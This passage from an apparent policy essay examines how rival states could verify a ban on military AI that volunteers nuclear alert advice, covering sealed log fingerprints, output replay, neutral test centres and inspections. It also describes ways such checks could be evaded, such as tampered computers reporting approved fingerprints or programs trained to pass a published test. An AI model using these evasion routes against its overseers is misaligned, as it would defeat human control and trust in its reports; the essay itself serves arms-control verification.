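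The pledge's benefits were also disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), supporters valued it as a sign of better relations and thought that a missile launched by accident would now miss any strategic target. Bruce Blair said that a Russian missile launched by mistake would automatically return to its previous target. If he was right, the pledge gave Americans no protection against an accidental launch.

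The inability to verify detargeting led to a dispute in Congress. Weldon, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on military research, counted 130 occasions on which Clinton had said that Russian missiles no longer pointed at Americans. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), he complained that the claim misled voters about the threat and proposed an amendment requiring the President to certify whether the United States could verify it. Ronald Dellums, a Democrat who spoke against the amendment, agreed that nobody could verify detargeting, but he objected to setting "a hurdle that no one can cross" and preferred a report to a certification.

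Waller (1997), in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, notes that on 25 January 1995 the Russian military mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible surprise attack, and that the next day Clinton repeated on television that no Russian missiles pointed at America. Waller was a fierce critic of the administration, but the episode still shows that de-targeting missiles does not prevent false alarms.

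The 1991 initiatives achieved much more. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its tactical nuclear weapons, which are mostly short-range, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. He also ended the Cold War practice of keeping strategic bombers on alert. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later, and Bush and Boris Yeltsin each announced further steps in January 1992. Koch calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal" in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, because the United States acted without waiting for an answer. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time.

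The United States and Russia evidently both made deep cuts, but Russia's record is less certain, and outsiders cannot confirm how completely it kept its pledges. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* quotes the Russian general Vladimir Verkhovtsev as saying that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defence troops and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had never publicly accounted for several other types, including nuclear artillery shells and mines. The department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat the complaint.

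The 1991 initiatives worked without inspectors partly because each government had its own reasons to want fewer of these weapons, especially while the Soviet Union was breaking up and might lose control of some. This fits Vaynman's argument in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make arms control possible. The cuts were also harder to reverse than detargeting, because rebuilding a dismantled warhead takes far longer than restoring a target list. A ban on unrequested advice would be as easy to reverse as detargeting, but it could still last, as many of the 1991 cuts did, if the governments that adopted it had their own reasons to want it.

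### Whether an unverifiable ban is worth having

Sceptics of arms control fear one-sided restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that shares this fear, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It also mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. On this view, the United States would switch off its software, and Russia or China would leave theirs on without Washington ever finding out.

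The harm from undetected cheating depends on what the cheater gains. A hidden missile adds directly to the threat. Hidden advisory software might give a rival an advantage by letting it raise its alert a few minutes sooner in a real emergency. It would also lead the rival into more needless alerts, which would endanger the complying state whether or not that state kept similar software. Although satellites cannot detect the software's advice, they can often detect bombers dispersing, and the complying state's commanders could respond to that as they do now.

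The self-interested argument for complying is that a state gains by not misleading itself. Suppose only one of the two states in the earlier escalation example adopts the ban, and this halves the number of steps its forces take in reply. Each step then leads to about 0.58 further steps after a full round instead of 1.17, and the crisis fades even though the rival has changed nothing. This assumes the rival is also reacting out of fear. If the rival is preparing a real attack, the complying state could lose its bombers by responding more slowly.

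If the ban serves a state's own interests, the state could simply give its forces a secret order, and Lin, who recommends self-restraint over agreements, comes close to saying that this would be enough. A public promise has modest additional benefits, though it does not give a rival proof of compliance. Legislators and auditors can ask whether the military is keeping the promise, a later government cannot drop it unnoticed, and officials in a rival state who want the same rule can cite it as an example.

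The history of detargeting suggests how a government could adopt a ban without creating false reassurance. It would describe only what it had done to its own systems, admit that it could not confirm what other states had done, and plan its forces as if those states had done nothing. It could also set a date to review the ban and ask then whether the rule would still be worthwhile if every rival were cheating. This would answer much of the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint, because officials would have no reason to overlook violations to preserve the rule.

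None of this would persuade a state that relies on silo missiles and believes that unrequested advice might save them. Such a state would give up the advice only if its rival did too, so it would need some evidence of the rival's conduct. That evidence could be inconclusive, as long as it raised the chance of discovery above *G* / *R* without exposing how either side's warning system works.

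## What each verification method could show

No single verification method covers all four questions about a state's compliance: what its software can do, whether the function that recommends escalation is on, what the system has done, and whether officers judged for themselves. The methods also differ in how many secrets they expose and how soon states could use them.

### Watching and notifying

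Rivals already watch each other's forces without permission. Satellites can photograph bombers at unfamiliar airfields, missile launchers outside their garrisons and empty submarine berths, and listening stations can pick up a rise in military radio traffic. Short alerts and steps taken indoors are much harder to detect. A satellite that photographs a base twice a day has about a 4 percent chance of catching an alert that lasts half an hour. Satellite photographs would not show that Russia's leaders had issued the preliminary command.

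Even perfect images would not answer any of the four questions, because bombers disperse in the same way whether a machine or a general first suggested dispersal. But a rival can use the images to judge when to ask for an explanation, without the watched state having to reveal any secrets.

States can use notifications to explain their actions to the other side in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Such notice might have prevented the alarm of March 1980, when Soviet training launches led American bomber command to raise its readiness. States could extend the practice to routine movements, such as sending submarines to sea ahead of a storm. A notice provides no evidence about software, and a state preparing an attack could send a false one, but officers could compare the notice with their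 satellite data.

### Exchanging rules and observing exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology ranks confidence-building measures by effort, from a public statement by one official to a multilateral agreement. An exchange of doctrine would be near the easy end. Each state would give the other its rules on who may propose an alert and what counts as a request for advice. A state could hand over a false version, but it would then have to train its officers on the real rules and keep those from leaking. Each state should leave out its alert criteria, because an enemy could learn from them how much it could do without provoking a response.

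States could also agree on how to test software. Participants in the institute's workshops thought that governments could be open about testing procedures without revealing sensitive methods. For example, two rivals might agree to give each advisory program 3,000 varied situations, ask it only for summaries, and count how many recommendations it makes anyway. Each would test its own software and announce the result. The other could not check the count. Developers could also train a program to pass a published test, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls teaching to the test. The main benefit may be that each military runs a test it would otherwise have skipped.

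An observed exercise would show more about what people do. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) recommends observing manoeuvres and inspecting bases to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It cites the Vienna Document, a European security agreement that provides for such visits to conventional forces. For nuclear command, a state could invite observers to a mock headquarters with invented data and stand-in displays. They could see whether the system gave advice without being asked, and whether a named officer had to propose and justify an alert.

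Officers in an observed exercise would know that they were being watched, and the software they used might not be the version in service. Observers would also learn something about the host's procedures and timing, but officers who had watched a rival's routine might be less likely to misread it in a crisis. The host would need to announce the exercise well ahead, since NATO's rehearsal in 1983 helped to cause a Soviet alert.

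### Inspection under agreed limits

A limited inspection starts with a short list of what inspectors may see. For a classifier with fixed messages, they might be allowed to see the list of messages and the cables between the program and its display. They could also look for AI chips, as Georgetown's CSET proposes in *AI Verification*. Escorts would stay with them throughout, as in nuclear arms control inspections. Such a visit could provide good evidence of what simple software can do and some evidence of its settings that day.

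CSET suggests detecting later changes by monitoring Van Eck radiation, the electromagnetic signals that leak from working electronics, because new software might produce a different pattern. Harack and colleagues call the idea very speculative and doubt that it would work against a state trying to deceive the monitor. A nuclear command would also be unlikely to accept it, because spies can use the same signals to reconstruct what is on a screen.

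Harack and colleagues propose a more promising way to protect code, using a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. One side brings its software, the other brings secret tests, and only the verdict leaves the building. However, verdicts can also reveal secrets. Suppose a rival could vary the strength of a simulated launch signal and learn each time whether the program reported an attack. Each answer would halve the possible range of the reporting threshold, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The facility should therefore test the wording of messages, not sensitivity, and release one verdict for a whole batch of tests. Nobody has built such a facility, and a state could still bring a different program from the one it uses.

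### How a digital fingerprint works

Cryptography can make a record hard to alter without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one word or a year of video. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint, or to create two different files with the same one.

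A state can therefore publish the fingerprint of a log and keep the log secret. If it later discloses the log, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the log has not changed since the state published the fingerprint, because changing even one character would have produced a different fingerprint.

Short records need extra protection because a rival could guess their contents. If a warning program can send only 2,520 different messages, the rival could calculate the fingerprint of each one and see which matches the sealed record's. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to every record before sealing it, and revealing the number only when it discloses the record.

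The state also needs to be able to disclose one entry without revealing the rest. Its computers can fingerprint every entry, join the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until one fingerprint is left. Publishing that last fingerprint commits the state to the contents of the whole log. To prove later that a particular entry was in a log of a million, the state discloses only the entry, its random number and 20 of the intermediate fingerprints.

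The proposal to use fingerprints in this way for military records goes back to Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted to ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own while allowing remotely controlled ones. A software change could turn one into the other, and they considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon had no autonomous option. They therefore proposed checking after an attack that a human had ordered it.

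The military would record and keep what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A device with an openly published design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", would store the time and a digital fingerprint of the record. A second box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired, so that inspectors could confirm that the order came first. An international organisation would collect the fingerprints.

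In his 2024 article, Altmann adds that the organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or those that seemed suspicious. It would ask for the original records after some months, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. He expects the equipment to be cheap and mostly familiar, though the scheme still needs development and testing. He sees political will as the main problem.

Delay would help less with nuclear warning. A drone's position is useless to an enemy after a year, but a warning system may combine its sensors in the same way for decades.

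### A disputed alert

Suppose North sends a neutral state one fingerprint of its headquarters logs every hour. On 4 March South's satellites photograph North's bombers at unfamiliar airfields, and South accuses North of acting on a machine's unrequested advice. In June North gives the neutral state these entries:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | Display shows "Probable launch, medium confidence" |
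| 02:16 | Duty officer asks for options |
| 02:17 | Program lists three options |
| 02:20 | Deputy commander proposes dispersing the bombers, citing a satellite report and a radar report |

The neutral state recalculates the fingerprint and finds that it matches the one it received at 03:00 on 4 March. It can tell South that the entries existed by then and that nobody has changed them since, so North did not make them up after South complained.

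South can still doubt almost everything else. The fingerprint cannot prove that the log was complete, so another screen might have shown "Disperse the bombers" at 02:15. The request at 02:16 might have come from a script that asked for options every minute. The deputy commander might have approved the dispersal without thinking. North also had 40 minutes to falsify the log between the last entry and the sealing.

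Sealing the log every minute would leave much less time for that. The schedule would have to stay the same in calm periods and in crises, because a sudden rise in the number of fingerprints would reveal that the headquarters was busy. For a similar reason, Harack and colleagues suggest that militaries send fingerprints either continuously or in daily or weekly bundles.

Other evidence can expose some gaps in the log. Gubrud and Altmann rely on a second record from the weapon, and a bomber base could likewise keep a sealed record of the orders it receives. If the bombers left at 02:30 and the headquarters log contained no proposal before then, the log would be incomplete. But nothing outside the headquarters would show that advice was missing from the log, because advice leaves no physical trace.

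The rule that only a named officer may propose an alert is easier to verify than the ban on machine advice. North can produce an officer's proposal for every alert that South observes, but it cannot produce evidence that no machine recommended the alert first. If both states adopted the rule, an observed alert without a sealed proposal would be evidence of a violation, although an officer could still submit a machine's recommendation under their own name.

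Software fingerprints have a similar weakness. CSET proposes fingerprinting the code that inspectors have approved, so they can later compare it with the installed version. A match on a disk does not prove that the computer was running the declared software. If inspectors ask the computer for its own fingerprint, a tampered computer could report the approved one.

Replaying the output is a stronger check. AI models often seem to give slightly different results when rerun, which would let a state blame any mismatch on randomness. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the key factors behind an output can reproduce it exactly. Inspectors could run North's declared model on the logged input in a neutral data centre. If North had deleted a sentence of advice from a logged summary, the replayed summary would include it. The replay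 would not show which text appeared on the commander's screen, or whether another model was also running.

### What warhead inspectors can do

Nuclear inspectors have also had to confirm a fact without learning a design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

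A detailed measurement of a warhead could reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, but the owner worries that it may secretly store the measurement, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged the light.

A zero-knowledge test compares a warhead with another that both sides accept as genuine, without recording the design. Suppose that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead add 300 counts at one detector and 700 at another. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts. If the tested warhead is identical, both detectors end at 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the two warheads match. A fake would give different totals.

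The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the tested one. An owner who cheats has a 50 percent chance of passing one round and about a 3 percent chance of passing five. Harack and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sébastien Philippe and colleagues on a physical comparison of this kind.

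Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for software, and participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshops suggested using them to review algorithms. A state might prove that a sealed list of messages contains no alert level without revealing the list. But the proof would apply to a file that may not be the one in use, whereas a warhead inspector measures the weapon itself. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements yet, and they see confidence-building measures as an option that could be available sooner.

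### What carries over from data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns commercial data centres. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. A nuclear command post falls between the two because its computers stay in one place, as in a data centre, but are at least as secret as a weapon.

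The biggest difference between large AI projects and a program that recommends nuclear alerts is size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months: security features in the chips, network monitors, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A program that recommends alerts might run on one server, whose electricity use would be smaller than a power meter's margin of error.

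Baker and colleagues think chip features and network monitors might still detect small-scale uses. However, the chip features are not yet secure enough to rely on. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies. The owner could also remove the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests special hardware could let states prove that their drones require a human in the loop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats such claims as more speculative, partly because a military might replace the verified chip when a conflict began.

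*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network monitoring device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

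Random checks are unlikely to find a rare violation. If a log of a million entries contained one forbidden recommendation, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. Auditors of a nuclear command would do better to concentrate on entries from the hours before a known alert.

The design also requires all traffic to pass through the device, in a physically monitored building. An isolated military network may have no outside connection to monitor, and the advice travels inside it from a server to a screen. The nearest equivalent would be a monitor on the display cable. Cankaya and colleagues use passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre to copy a signal without altering it. A splitter on the display cable would provide better evidence than a log the state writes itself. But the rival's engineers would have to vet equipment on a missile-warning line,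 and spoken advice would bypass the splitter.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet. That is reasonable for a commercial data centre, but a missile-warning centre is among the sites a government would be least willing to let a rival inspect. Sealed logs and replayed outputs carry over better to nuclear command systems because they work as well for one server as for thousands.

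### Checks inside each state

A government's own auditors can examine all four questions without revealing its secrets to a rival. They can read the code, check the settings, compare the logs with what officers remember and make unannounced visits. The American investigations of 1980 and 1981 are a good precedent. They supplied most of the public record of those years' false alarms.

A rival would see only the auditors' public summary and would have to decide whether to believe it. Russia and China have no comparable public record of legislators investigating their nuclear warning systems, so audits would do more to reassure them about the United States than to reassure the United States about them.

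Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors miss. Baker and colleagues recommend that employees meet regularly with verifiers and have confidential access to their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise false ones. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. In a nuclear command, the verifier would have to be a cleared inspector or legislative committee from the same country, because reporting to a rival would be espionage.

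Whistleblowing is less reliable in a secret military team than in a company because fewer people are involved. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. If all of them knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. For a secret military team of 12, it would be 11 percent. Members of such a team are also probably less willing to talk.

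### A package for two distrustful states

The ratings in the table are rough judgments of the evidence each method could provide. The ratings for national checks describe what a state's own auditors could learn.

| Method | Does the function exist? | Is it on? | Has the system used it? | Did humans judge? | Secrets at risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation and notifications | None | None | None, but they show when to ask | None | Very few | In use |
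| Exchange of doctrine and test standards | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | Few, if alert criteria stay secret | Possible now |
| Observed exercises | Weak | None | None | Weak | Procedures and timing | Precedents in conventional forces |
| Limited inspection | Good for simple software | Some, that day | None | None | Layout and software | Precedents for missiles |
| Neutral test centre | Good for the program supplied | None | None | None | Warning thresholds, if tests are badly designed | Not built |
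| Sealed logs, with replay | Weak | Weak | Some | Weak | Few until disclosure | Parts exist |
| Monitor on the display cable | Weak | Some | Good for that cable | None | Warning data and timing | Design stage |
| National auditors and whistleblowers | Good | Good | Good | Some | Few | Established in some states |

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states still regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers.

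Su and colleagues recommend starting with concrete goals that states can achieve soon. Two states that distrust each other could realistically take these steps:

1. Each publishes a rule that software may not volunteer advice to raise the alert and that only a named officer may propose it.
2. They notify each other of missile tests, large exercises and routine movements that might look like preparations for war, and agree on a channel for questions about alerts.
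3. They agree on a test for unrequested advice. Each state's auditors apply it and publish a short summary, and its staff get a protected way to report violations.
4. Each sends fingerprints of its logs to a neutral intermediary on a fixed schedule, without promising to disclose the logs.
5. After a year or two, they observe one of each other's exercises with stand-in displays.

Altmann suggests using sealed records with a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure even before a treaty exists. The fourth step would reveal very little and cost little, and a state that skipped it could not later prove that its records were old. Each state would probably disclose only records that helped its case. A refusal to disclose would be hard to interpret, because an innocent state might also want to protect its warning system.

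Suppose that foreign intelligence, an insider and an inconsistency in the records each had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a violation. The chance that at least one of them would expose it is about 14 percent. By the earlier rule, that would deter a state only if its gain from cheating was less than about a seventh of what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. The package therefore suits governments that see only a modest advantage in unrequested advice.
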